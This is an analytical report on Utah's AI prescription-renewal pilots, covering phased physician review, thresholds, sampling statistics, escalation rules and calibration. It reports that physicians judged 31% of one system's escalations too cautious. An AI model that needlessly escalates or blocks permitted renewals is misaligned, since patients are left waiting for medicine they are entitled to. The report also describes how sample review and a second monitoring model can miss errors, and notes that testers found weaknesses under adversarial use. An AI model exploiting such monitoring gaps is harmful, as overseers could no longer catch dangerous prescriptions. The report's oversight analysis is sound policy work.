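Schedule C, the formulary, lists 192 drugs, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives, inhalers, thyroid hormone and vitamins. Lisinopril and ibuprofen are both on it, so the woman in the example could ask for both, and the software's interaction check would have to catch the combination. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The monitoring exclusion must be narrow, since doctors ordinarily use blood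 tests to follow patients on lisinopril, metformin and thyroid hormone, all of which are listed. The memo also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and adding safeguards for several others.

Before a renewal, the patient proves her identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. The software compares the prescription with pharmacy dispensing records and either recommends renewal or hands the case to a physician. Schedule B then lays down who reads the result:

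- In phase one, which covers the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
- In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, renewals go straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every one of them afterwards.
- In phase three, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. They also analyse escalated cases every quarter, and the company reviews performance and clinical outcomes once a year.

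Published summaries differ on whether the 250 in phase one refers to renewals or patients. Dinsmore's summary and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* both describe phase one as the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, gives 250 patients followed by 1,000 patients, which matches the contract. JD Supra's article also lists pain medicines among the exclusions, although Schedule C contains naproxen, celecoxib and many others.

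The two readings lead to very different amounts of checking. Schedule C sorts its drugs into nine broad groups, so with 250 renewals in each group, a physician would review 2,250 renewals before release. Counting patients also leaves the mix of drugs to chance. If 250 patients were spread evenly over the list, there would be little more than one patient per drug. Most patients probably ask for the most common drugs, so the software could handle hardly any requests in phase one for the five anticoagulants and antiplatelet drugs, which can cause serious bleeding.

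Patients can ask for more than one drug, so 250 patients may produce well over 250 renewals. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription.

Accounts of phase two also conflict. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check only a 10% sample in that phase. The state gave a different account in April, when it answered its medical licensing board's call to suspend the pilot. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), clinicians must review renewals soon after the software issues them in phase two, and random sampling does not begin until phase three. Schedule B has the same order and covers every renewal for the 1,000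 patients. The signed text does not provide for a lighter phase two, but the director of the AI policy office may amend Schedule B in writing to allow one.

Doctronic does not have to meet a numerical threshold to move from one phase to the next. In phase one, Schedule B requires the company to measure the share of requests that the software approves, the physicians' agreement rate, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. In phase two, the company must also measure how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. In its April letter, the state promised that Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the next phase, but did not define the term.

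Leaving this to the regulator's judgement has some merit, because the regulator can hold a company back for one grave error even when its average looks excellent. But nobody outside the state government can tell whether Doctronic has passed, or whether the standard changed while the results were coming in.

Doctronic was still in phase one in August 2026, Fierce Healthcare reported, and Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, described the same arrangement in October. The company has thus spent nearly all of its first contractual year under prior review. Either fewer than 250 patients have used the service or the state wants more evidence. On these accounts, the program had not yet renewed prescriptions autonomously, although it made headlines for doing so.

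### Legion Health and August AI

Legion Health's agreement with Utah, signed in mid-March 2026, applies the same design to psychiatric medicines. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that the software can renew drugs from a fixed list for patients already taking them, but cannot diagnose, start a treatment, change a dose or switch medicines. According to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*, the pilot excludes antipsychotics and controlled drugs, including benzodiazepines. Patients must be stable, be under a psychiatrist's treatment plan and have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year. Any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy sends the case to a human clinician at once.

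Unlike Doctronic, Legion has to meet numerical thresholds. Physicians review its first 250 renewals before release and must agree with more than 98% of them, which allows at most four disagreements. They review the next 1,000 after release and must agree with more than 99%, which allows at most nine. The higher threshold makes sense because a mistake in this second group reaches the patient before a physician sees it. Random monthly checks follow.

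DevStyler, a technology site, counts the first 250 as requests rather than renewals. A request may end in escalation instead of a renewal. If Legion's software escalated as often as Doctronic's does, 250 requests would include only about 180 renewals to test. Coverage of the signing describes the rules but gives no results.

August AI won approval in October 2026 for a service similar to Doctronic's. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), another law firm's account, describes 30-, 60- or 90-day refills of non-controlled maintenance drugs for stable adults. The software checks pharmacy records, looks for interactions and gaps in treatment, and screens patients for suicidal thoughts. It may not start a drug or change a dose. At first, licensed prescribers review refills before release. Retrospective review comes only in later phases. August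 AI needs the regulators' written approval, not just a certain number of patients, before it reduces human oversight. The service had not begun by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

The state approved a third company, Expect Fitness, at the same time. Its software assigns diagnosis codes to women with pelvic floor problems based on a questionnaire, then drafts an exercise plan, but does not prescribe drugs. Physical therapists review the plans in the initial phase, which had not started either.

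### Nolla Health's first prescriptions

Nolla Health's pilot, which opened on 5 October 2026, goes further than the renewal services because its software writes initial prescriptions. The app is for Utah adults with mild to moderate acne. A patient fills in a medical questionnaire and photographs her face from five angles. The software scores the acne and selects a treatment from eight topical medicines, some custom-mixed by a pharmacy. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that they include retinoids and antibacterial treatments. The list excludes hormone therapies and oral drugs, including the powerful acne drug isotretinoin. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that patients who are pregnant or have a weakened immune system are ineligible.

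Acne is a sensible place to begin because it is visible in a photograph and the most likely side effects of the creams are redness, dryness and peeling. For the same reasons, success with acne would be limited evidence about conditions that cannot be photographed.

This pilot's phases are shorter than Doctronic's. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes a plan in which a physician reads every prescription before release until the pilot has treated 100 patients. The software then prescribes by itself for another 400 patients, and a physician reviews those cases weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of cases monthly. Holland & Knight and Cybernews report that two physicians review every prescription in the first phase.

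The reports disagree here too. NDTV Profit counts prescriptions instead of patients. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, puts the second phase at about 500 patients. ASCO AI in Oncology also gives 500, but with daily rather than weekly review. The 500 is probably a running total, since 100 and 400 add up to it. The frequency of review matters more to patients than the count, because someone who should never have received a retinoid might use it for up to a week before a physician intervenes under weekly review, compared with a night or two under daily review.

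According to Holland & Knight, Nolla can advance only if physicians agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it never misses a "hard stop", a condition that disqualifies the patient from the drug and requires immediate escalation to a physician. Combining the two requirements is a good idea because an agreement rate alone counts prescribing a retinoid to a pregnant woman the same as making a debatable choice between two creams. Under the hard-stop rule, a single error like the retinoid prescription would keep Nolla from advancing.

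Nolla must also report adverse events to the state within 24 hours, and a physician chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews. The pilot runs for a year, and the state may renew it for two more. In early November, HealthDay still described the second and third phases as plans.

| Pilot | Prior review | Retrospective review of every case | Sample review | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
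| Doctronic: renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5% to 10% a month | "Consistent safety", with no number |
| Legion Health: psychiatric renewals | First 250 renewals | Next 1,000 renewals | Random monthly checks | Agreement above 98%, then above 99% |
| Nolla Health: initial acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
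| August AI: renewals | Initial phase | Later phases | Not specified | Written approval from the state |

The state has set the strictest standard for psychiatric renewals and a looser one for initial acne prescriptions. It seems to have given more weight to the danger of the drugs than to the difficulty of the task.

### Doctronic's first five months

Only Doctronic has published results from live use in Utah. In May 2026 the state released a data sheet on the first five months, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main percentages. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations. After a second physician reviewed the disputed ones, 97% of all recommendations had been endorsed by at least one physician. Physicians judged 69% of the escalations appropriate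 and 31% too cautious.

Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages come out as follows.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Renewal recommended | 720 |
| Endorsed by the first physician | about 655 |
| Endorsed only by the second physician | about 43 |
| Endorsed by neither | about 22 |
| Escalated to a physician | 280 |
| Escalation judged appropriate | about 193 |
| Escalation judged too cautious | about 87 |

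In the disputed cases, the first physician typically wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before renewing, so a disagreement was not necessarily a dangerous mistake. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements on a published scale of medical risk, and none rated above "minor-to-moderate". These findings are reassuring, though the company did the rating itself.

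The 97% figure should be read more cautiously than the 91%, because second physicians reviewed only the disagreements and not the 655 renewals that the first physician had approved. Their review could therefore raise the figure but never lower it. Yet they overruled about two thirds of the objections they saw, which suggests that Doctronic's physicians differ a good deal about what a safe renewal requires.

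As a rough calculation, suppose the two physicians are equally strict, so that each would object to 65 of the 720 recommendations, and that they object together in 22 cases. The second physician would then object to 43 renewals that the first had approved, and both would approve about 612 of the 720. The software's endorsement rate would therefore be 85% if both physicians must approve, 91% if only the first must, and 97% if approval from either is enough.

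Doctronic would miss a 95% threshold like Nolla's if only the first physician's verdict counted, but would meet it if agreement from either physician were enough. It would miss Legion's 98% threshold both ways. A threshold means little unless the state also specifies who reviews each case and what happens when reviewers disagree. Nolla's arrangement is better in this respect because two physicians review every prescription in its first phase, including those that look fine, but it still needs a rule for split decisions.

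The escalations are more informative about the software than the agreement rate alone, because a program can reach almost any agreement rate by escalating every difficult case. In the worked example, the first physician wanted something more before renewal in about 258 cases, made up of 65 disputed recommendations and 193 appropriate escalations. The software escalated three quarters of these cases and recommended renewal in the rest. If a second physician's approval settles a dispute, the share the software missed falls to about a tenth. These fractions are approximate because each escalation apparently had only one reader.

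Doctronic's software sorted the requests far better than a program that approved every one would have. Physicians objected to its decisions on 65 of the 1,000 requests. They would have objected to 258 if every request had been approved, assuming that a physician who called an escalation too cautious would have renewed the drug.

Because physicians reviewed the renewals before release, those 65 objections came before anyone got the medicine. In phase two, all 720 renewals would go to the pharmacy before any physician review. A physician's request for a kidney test would then reach a patient who already had up to 90 days of tablets and might see less reason to get tested.

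Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. They know the system and see many cases, but they work for or with a company that needs good results to advance. The state's AI office has since begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the expansion of October 2026 also brings in third-party evaluators. The five-month figures lack a check by an outside physician who reads a random set of cases without knowing the software's recommendation or the first reviewer's verdict.

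The published accounts also don't give the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare mentions a small sample. If the 91% came from 100 recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 95%, allowing only for chance. With 250, the range would be about 87% to 94%.

The patients are also not a random selection. In its May memo, the state acknowledged an unknown bias in who chooses to use the service. The first people to try a renewal chatbot may be younger or healthier than the average person on long-term medicine, which would make the results look better, or they may lack a regular doctor and have sparse records, which would make the results look worse.

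Physicians found 31% of the escalations too cautious. The state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and wrote that it was in no rush to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients an unnecessary wait, but it would also change the system that the physicians had tested, and some of the newly approved cases would probably belong with a doctor. An agreement rate measured before the change would be weak evidence about the newly approved cases.

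### How much a few hundred cases can prove

If physicians review 100 prescriptions and find no harmful error, the true rate of harmful errors could still be nearly 3%. At a rate of 3%, the chance of finding none in 100 cases is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%, and statisticians normally rule out a rate only if it makes the observed result less likely than that. When reviewers find no harmful errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives roughly the highest rate that can't be ruled out.

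| Cases with no harmful error | Highest true rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% |
| 250 | about 1.2% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |

Nolla's first phase therefore can't rule out a rate of harmful prescriptions as high as about 1 in 35, and Doctronic's can't rule out 1 in 85. Such rates are tolerable if the harm is peeling skin, but they would be alarming for an anticoagulant. Even at the 0.3% rate, a service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year would issue 300 harmful ones.

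A percentage threshold has the same problem. On 100 cases, a 95% threshold permits five disagreements. Software with a long-run physician agreement rate of 92% should fail, but it would pass by chance about 18% of the time. A good system can also fail by chance. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases, and Fadul told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases. Software with a true agreement rate of exactly 96% would still fail about 21% of the time.

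So on 100 cases, the test is nearly as likely to reject the system Nolla claims to have as to accept a clearly worse one. The second phase, with 400 patients, separates the two much better: the 92% system passes less than 2% of the time and the 96% system about 87% of the time. But in that phase, prescriptions go out before a physician sees them. Keeping prior review for the first 500 patients would have taken some physician hours, but it would have given the state a much more reliable result before it took the larger risk.

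Legion's stricter 98% threshold, applied to 250 renewals, is harder to pass by luck, but software with a true agreement rate of 97% would still exceed it about 13% of the time.

How well Nolla's rule on hard stops screens out unsafe software depends on how many disqualified patients turn up. If only five of the first 100 are pregnant or otherwise excluded, software that misses 20% of such patients has a 33% chance of catching all five and passing. The state could test the software directly, at no risk to anyone, on a few hundred invented patients with hard stops. A physician can also recognise a missed hard stop only if it is in the record, so a case in which the patient never disclosed a pregnancy counts as an agreement.

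All of these calculations assume that cases are independent, but they are not, because a language model given the same instructions tends to repeat the same mistake. If it mishandles one drug, it may do so for every patient who takes that drug, and reviewing 250 patients who take other drugs would not expose the error. A company may also replace the underlying model or rewrite its instructions between phases. TechTarget cites Michelle Mello of Stanford, who warns that vendors may substantially change an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. The simplest remedy would be to restart the count after a major change, at least for the affected drugs.

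### What a 10% sample finds

By the last phase, most patients get a prescription that no physician ever reads. Suppose Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are bad. A 10% sample has a 90% chance of leaving out each bad prescription and a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of leaving out all five, so it has a 41% chance of including at least one. With a 5% sample, which Schedule B also allows, that chance drops to 23%.

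These figures overstate how well sample review works, because they assume that the physician recognises every bad prescription in the sample. Automation bias makes that assumption doubtful. If physicians recognised four out of five bad prescriptions, reviewing a 10% sample would have a 34% chance of catching at least one.

Sampling is more likely to catch a bad prescription as months pass or volume grows. If five bad prescriptions went out every month, a 10% sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one within six months. By then 30 patients would have received one, and the sample would have included three on average. With 10,000 renewals a month and the same error rate, one month's sample would almost certainly include some of the 50 bad prescriptions, but about 45 would go unreviewed.

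A random sample is the right way to estimate how often the software makes mistakes. To protect patients, it makes more sense for physicians to concentrate on cases where a mistake would do the most harm, for example by reading every anticoagulant renewal and a small random share of the rest. Schedule B adds a quarterly analysis of escalated cases, but the software has already referred those to a physician, and the dangerous mistakes are among the renewals it approved without flagging any uncertainty.

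Doctronic also plans to have a second language model check every conversation for invented facts, departures from guidelines and warning signs that the first model missed. This would cost little and cover the 90% or more of conversations that physicians don't review. But two similar models may miss the same errors, and if the first model never asked the patient about ibuprofen, the second has no more information than the first. The company could estimate how much the automatic check misses by counting the bad renewals that it passed but physicians caught in their sample.

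## Patient information and escalation to a clinician

Software that renews prescriptions remotely can use only what the patient tells it and what it can look up. In Doctronic's pilot, it mainly looks up the patient's record of dispensed medicines through Surescripts, a network that American pharmacies and prescribers use to exchange prescription data. A doctor who has treated someone for years also has test results, diagnoses, hospital letters and notes on what to monitor. In a May 2026 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compared the two kinds of record and considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain the fuller one.

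### What a fill record leaves out

| What the prescriber needs to know | Fill record | Full health record |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | No results | Blood tests and their trend |
| Blood pressure trend | Only changes of drug or dose, which hint at it | Clinic readings, including pressure that is now too low |
| Pregnancy | At most a clue, such as prescribed prenatal vitamins | An entry, if the patient has told a clinician |
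| A drug stopped at hospital discharge | The old prescription may still look active | A discharge summary, often with the reason |
| A bad reaction to a drug | A gap in refills, with no reason | A description, even of a reaction to a single dose |
| A new diagnosis, such as bipolar disorder | A new drug for it, if a doctor prescribed one | An entry in the list of diagnoses |

The discharge case is the most worrying because the pilot's other checks can all be falsely reassuring. Suppose hospital doctors stop a woman's lisinopril after severe dehydration from a stomach bug damages her kidneys. She still has the bottle at home and photographs it for the app. The name on the label matches hers, and the fill record shows a recent supply at the same dose. Doctronic's software escalates the case if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, but a hospital that stops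 a drug may not write a new prescription. The remaining safeguard is a question about recent changes in her health, and she may not connect the stomach bug with her blood pressure tablets.

Asking the patient can fill some of the other gaps. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires its software to ask whether the patient has completed the appropriate laboratory tests. Most people can remember whether they had blood taken, though far fewer can give the result.

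A full health record has gaps too. According to the memo, about 96% of American hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified electronic records in 2021, but the systems often fail to exchange data. A record from a clinic the woman left two years ago would not include last month's hospital stay, and no record would show a pregnancy she hasn't yet discovered.

The pilot could fragment patients' records further. Its agreement waives a telehealth rule that requires the provider to create a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic must log the software's decisions, but the patient's next doctor may learn of a renewal only from the fill record.

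### Utah's choice of a voluntary health record

The office considered three options:

- **Option A, a hard requirement.** Doctronic may renew a prescription only if it can retrieve the patient's health record from another provider, or if the patient agrees to a free telehealth appointment with a Doctronic clinician, who then starts a record.
- **Option B, encouragement.** Doctronic must recommend the same two routes on the patient's first or second visit. Patients may decline both, and Doctronic records why, for example because of privacy or because they have no previous doctor.
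- **Option C, no change.**

Options A and B therefore differ only in what happens to a patient who has no retrievable record and refuses the appointment. The software does not renew her prescription under A, but under B it can still decide whether to, based on her answers and the fill record.

The office recommended B. It argued that many ordinary renewals are approved with little more information. Emergency doctors may have only Surescripts or the patient's memory to go on, and covering clinicians often approve refill requests from a queue without studying each one. Utah also lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own file, for either 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The office also worried that a hard requirement would exclude some patients, and it wanted data on why people decline.

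The memo contains the best objection to this choice. The office conceded that a patient's history matters most in chronic disease, because whether a dose is still right depends on changes in kidney function, blood pressure or mood. Doctronic's pilot mostly covers chronic disease. An emergency doctor without records can at least examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her, but software working from a text conversation can do neither. Critics of the pilot have made the same point. In a joint letter to the chair of Utah's medical licensing board, the American College of Physicians wrote that renewal decisions are often more complex than they first appear. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) lists overdue laboratory work among the things a renewal may depend on.

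Neither of the office's two answers is very convincing. It noted that the formulary already leaves out the drugs for which a full record matters most, but the memo itself describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, which is still on the formulary. It also noted that physicians review every renewal in phase one, but they start from the same incomplete file. They can ask for a missing test, as they typically did when they disputed the software's recommendations in the first five months, but after phase one the prescription would already have gone to the pharmacy by the time they asked.

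The free appointment in Options A and B only partly makes up for a missing health record, because a clinician on a first video call can take a history but cannot see how the patient's kidney function has changed over three years. Setting the requirement by drug would make more sense. Someone renewing cetirizine for hay fever hardly needs a health record, while someone renewing lisinopril needs a recent kidney test whether or not she agrees to share the rest of her record. The office took this approach for a few drugs, including the anticoagulant apixaban.

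### Handing over too little and too much

The software should escalate a case to a clinician when the available information is not good enough. If it escalates too few cases, it renews prescriptions that a clinician would have stopped or changed. Escalating too many makes patients wait for no medical benefit and takes physicians' time away from harder cases. In Utah, physicians thought the software had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it escalated.

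Reducing wrong renewals usually increases needless escalations, and vice versa, so the right balance depends on how harmful each mistake is. Suppose that wrongly renewing a drug does 50 times as much harm as needlessly escalating a request, and let *p* be the probability that a given renewal would be wrong. If a needless escalation counts as one unit of harm, renewing has an expected harm of 50*p*. Escalating has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, because it is needless only if the renewal would have been fine. The software should escalate when 50*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which happens when *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. For a drug whose wrongful renewal is only four times as harmful as a needless escalation, the threshold would be 20%.

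A single limit for all 192 drugs on Doctronic's list would therefore be too lax for some and too strict for others. The calculation also assumes that delay does little harm. That is true of an allergy tablet, but going a few days without an anticoagulant can lead to a stroke. For such drugs, the company needs enough physicians on duty to answer quickly, or it will have to choose between two serious risks.

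### Fixed triggers

A list of fixed triggers is the simplest way to decide what to escalate. A request for a drug outside the formulary never qualifies for automatic renewal. A dangerous interaction, a warning symptom or a mismatch between the bottle and the fill record can send the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists in Utah can also ask for a physician, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI. Nolla's hard stops, such as pregnancy, are fixed triggers too.

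Anyone can test fixed triggers. An inspector can enter 50 invented patients who take a dangerous combination of drugs and count how many the software escalates. If ordinary program code enforces the rule, the result should be the same every time. The result is less dependable if a language model must recognise the trigger in conversation, because patients describe the same problem in many ways. Someone with internal bleeding may mention only that he has felt tired and his stools look like tar.

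Some of Doctronic's triggers are too vague to test from outside. The agreement requires the software to escalate when clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but doesn't give the thresholds. It also limits how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician, without giving a number.

### Renewing apixaban

Apixaban dosing shows what more precise rules would look like. Many patients take this anti-clotting drug for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, but too high a dose can cause serious bleeding. The standard dose for atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice a day. Doctors halve it for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: age 80 or older, weight 60 kg or less, and blood creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly.

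Suppose a man turned 80 last month, weighs 75 kg and has taken the standard dose for three years. His identity document gives his age, and the fill record shows regular refills of the standard dose. That dose is still right if his creatinine is 1.2, but he should take half as much if it has risen to 1.6, a change he probably wouldn't feel.

In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that each request for apixaban begin with questions about:

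- unusual bruising, black stools, blood in the urine, coughing up blood, or long bleeding from small injuries
- neurological symptoms that could mean bleeding inside the skull
- newly started drugs that interact with apixaban, such as aspirin or anti-inflammatory painkillers
- recent or planned invasive procedures

A single "yes" would send the case to a physician. If the man answered "no" throughout and had current laboratory results on file, he would get a first 30-day supply. At about day 90 he would have to see a physician, who would check his kidney function and whether he still needed the drug. After that, a physician would review his case twice a year. The software would handle the renewals in between, asking the same questions each time.

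For this man, the laboratory requirement matters more than the questions, because he could answer every question honestly and still be taking twice the dose he should. The requirement would also partly override Option B, since he could refuse to share his whole record but would still have to supply a kidney result. However, the office did not define "current", and a result from 11 months ago might predate the change in his kidneys.

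The questions also need work. The one about painkillers covers only drugs the patient has started recently, so a man who has taken ibuprofen for years could truthfully answer "no". The general interaction check should catch the combination, but only if he lists ibuprofen among his medicines. Bruising is common on anticoagulants, so escalating every bruise could produce many unnecessary reviews. But a patient with signs of bleeding in the brain needs an ambulance and should not wait for a physician to open the case.

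Refusing him also carries a risk. If he has two tablets left and no recent blood test, the proposal, applied strictly, would leave him without protection against a stroke. The memo doesn't cover this situation, but a physician could authorise a week's supply while he gets the test, or a pharmacist might use the emergency refill rule.

The same safeguards would apply to rivaroxaban, which is also an anticoagulant, and to clopidogrel, which stops platelets from clumping. For steroids such as prednisone, the office wanted to ban automatic renewal of short courses with a falling dose. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a physician at day 60 and then every three months, for checks on blood sugar, bone density and the adrenal glands, which steroids can suppress. Patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit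 at day 90.

These rules are sensible, but their coverage is uneven. The formulary also contains other diuretics, including hydrochlorothiazide and furosemide, which can disturb the body's salts much as chlorthalidone does. The memo proposes no blood test for any of them, or for lisinopril. The woman in the earlier example could keep renewing her lisinopril without a kidney test on file, although she would need one if she took chlorthalidone.

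### Which safeguards Utah adopted

Utah appears to have adopted some of these proposals but has published few details. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated slide deck for the medical licensing board, lists "improved EHR [electronic health record] and continuity of care requirements" among the changes to Doctronic's pilot. That wording is consistent with Option B but doesn't confirm it. The slides also mention a clarified process for "certain drugs", which could mean the full apixaban schedule or just a few extra questions.

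Sources disagree on how many drugs the state removed. The slides mention one, while HealthDay reported in November 2026 that the state had dropped two, and neither source gives names. The signed formulary had 192 drugs and Fierce Healthcare counted 191 in August, which suggests the state had removed one by then. It was most likely flecainide, the only drug the office singled out for removal in the memo. The state may have removed a second drug later, or HealthDay's number may be wrong.

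### Escalation based on the model's own uncertainty

Fixed triggers catch only problems that someone has foreseen. To catch other difficult cases, a developer can have the software estimate how likely each decision is to be right and escalate the case if the estimate falls below a threshold. With a language model, the developer can have it include the estimate in its answer as a percentage, or run the same case several times and measure how often the answers agree.

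The estimates are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning they match how often the software is right. If it estimates a 95% chance of being right on each of 200 renewals, about 190 should be correct. An overconfident system might give the same estimates when only 170 are correct.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests and renews every prescription to which the software gives at least 95%.

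| Software's estimate | Requests | Correct if calibrated | Correct if overconfident | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 594 | 570 | Renew |
| 95% | 200 | 190 | 170 | Renew |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 130 | Escalate |

Both systems escalate 200 requests and renew 800 prescriptions, but the calibrated system gets 16 renewals wrong (2%) and the overconfident one gets 60 wrong (7.5%). A regulator who looked only at the escalation rate would miss this difference. To detect it, the regulator would have to compare the software's estimates with physicians' decisions separately for each group of drugs, because a system can be well calibrated overall but overconfident about anticoagulants.

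The software's estimates have to be higher for good decisions than for bad ones, as well as being calibrated. Software that gave every request a 91% chance of being decided correctly, and was right 91% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding what to escalate. It would renew everything if the threshold were 90% and escalate everything if it were 95%.

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that calibrated escalation is a minimum condition for letting AI prescribe without a clinician. It cites research showing that language models tend to be overconfident. According to Medical Economics (2026), Doctronic's system escalates uncertain cases to human clinicians, but the Utah agreement doesn't specify how the company measures uncertainty or require it to test calibration. Utah does require monthly figures on how often physicians agree with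 the software. Collecting the software's uncertainty estimate for each of these cases would add little work.

LaRocco and colleagues also want the software to distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty is aleatoric when the case is hard for anyone because the evidence supports several treatments. It is epistemic when the system lacks knowledge, for example because its training data included few similar patients. They argue that a physician should see the competing options in an aleatoric case, but only the patient's data in an epistemic one, since a poorly founded recommendation could sway the physician.

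Both approaches have trouble when nobody has collected a relevant fact. If a patient doesn't mention that she is pregnant, the software may rate renewing her lisinopril as very likely to be correct because everything in her file supports it. Calibrated estimates account for how much such cases lower the software's average accuracy, but they can't show which patient is pregnant.

### What prescribers thought of calibrated escalation

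LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 American clinicians who can prescribe, reached through email lists at several institutions. Three quarters were physicians, and nearly all the rest were nurse practitioners. Most came from a single university-affiliated hospital system. Since 86% already used AI at work, unfamiliarity with it is unlikely to explain their answers.

Support for AI prescribing without a clinician's approval was low. The most popular use was renewing low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, which 23.5% supported. This is close to what Doctronic does. Support for the same renewals was 14% for patients with complex conditions. Support for new prescriptions and for renewals of high-risk drugs was about 5% or less.

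The survey then described an agent that automatically sends a case to a clinician when its calibrated confidence falls below a threshold. Asked how much this would affect their willingness to permit AI prescribing, 67.4% of respondents chose the strongest answer, that they would not permit it without such a mechanism. This doesn't mean that two thirds would accept AI prescribing with it, because the question had no option for people who would refuse either way, and the low support elsewhere in the survey suggests there were many of them.

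Respondents also rated the safety of two agents against one that never escalates, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). The agent with calibrated escalation averaged 3.71 and the one with uncalibrated escalation averaged 2.06, so respondents considered badly calibrated escalation less safe than none. This can be reasonable, because physicians may be less careful if they believe the software will flag its own mistakes. But the survey did not test working systems, and the word "uncalibrated" may itself have lowered the ratings.

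Only 5.3% of respondents thought the AI company should have the main responsibility for setting the threshold. No single option won a majority, but 59.5% chose regulators, independent clinical boards or similar bodies. In Utah, by contrast, one of Doctronic's founders has said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals.

Respondents agreed less on what an escalated case should include. When several drugs were defensible, 71% wanted to see the options with the system's confidence in each. When the training data included few similar patients, 46.9% wanted only the clinical data, and 36.9% still wanted the options. LaRocco and colleagues' advice to withhold the recommendation in such cases therefore has support from some of the prescribers surveyed, but not a majority.

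The paper includes a fair counterargument that uncertainty estimates may be unreliable in real clinics, and that a narrow scope with cautious rules might keep patients safe instead. Utah has mostly taken this approach. It is defensible while physicians read every case, but harder to defend once they read only a sample, because the software then has to detect unforeseen problems by itself.

### Identity checks and false answers

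Escalation also depends on the software dealing with the right patient. Doctronic has to verify identities to a federal standard called IAL2, through a company such as CLEAR or ID.me. It then matches the verified name to the one on the prescription label. Verification keeps out strangers and stops one person from opening several accounts to collect the same drug repeatedly. If the names don't match, the software refers the patient to technical support by email instead of escalating to a physician. A woman who recently married and changed her name could therefore run out of tablets.

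A patient can pass an identity check and still give false answers. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reported concerns that people with addictions could manipulate the system to get drugs. The formulary excludes controlled medicines, but it includes a headache medicine that contains butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said outside testers also found potential weaknesses under adversarial use, but it judged that the pilot's guardrails make harm to typical users much less likely.

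A more common problem is probably the otherwise honest patient who leaves out a symptom because she wants her usual tablets today. If she once reported bruising and then waited two days for a physician, she may not mention it next time. Other patients forget, or don't count a supermarket painkiller as a medicine. The software can reduce these errors by asking patients what they took for pain last week instead of whether they use anti-inflammatory drugs, and by comparing their answers with earlier ones.

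Doctronic's software must escalate when it detects conflicting information, but it can detect a conflict only if it has other information to compare with a patient's answer. If a patient denies any kidney trouble, a health record showing worsening results on three kidney tests would conflict with her answer, but a fill record showing regular refills of lisinopril would not.

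## Accuracy of AI diagnosis and prescribing

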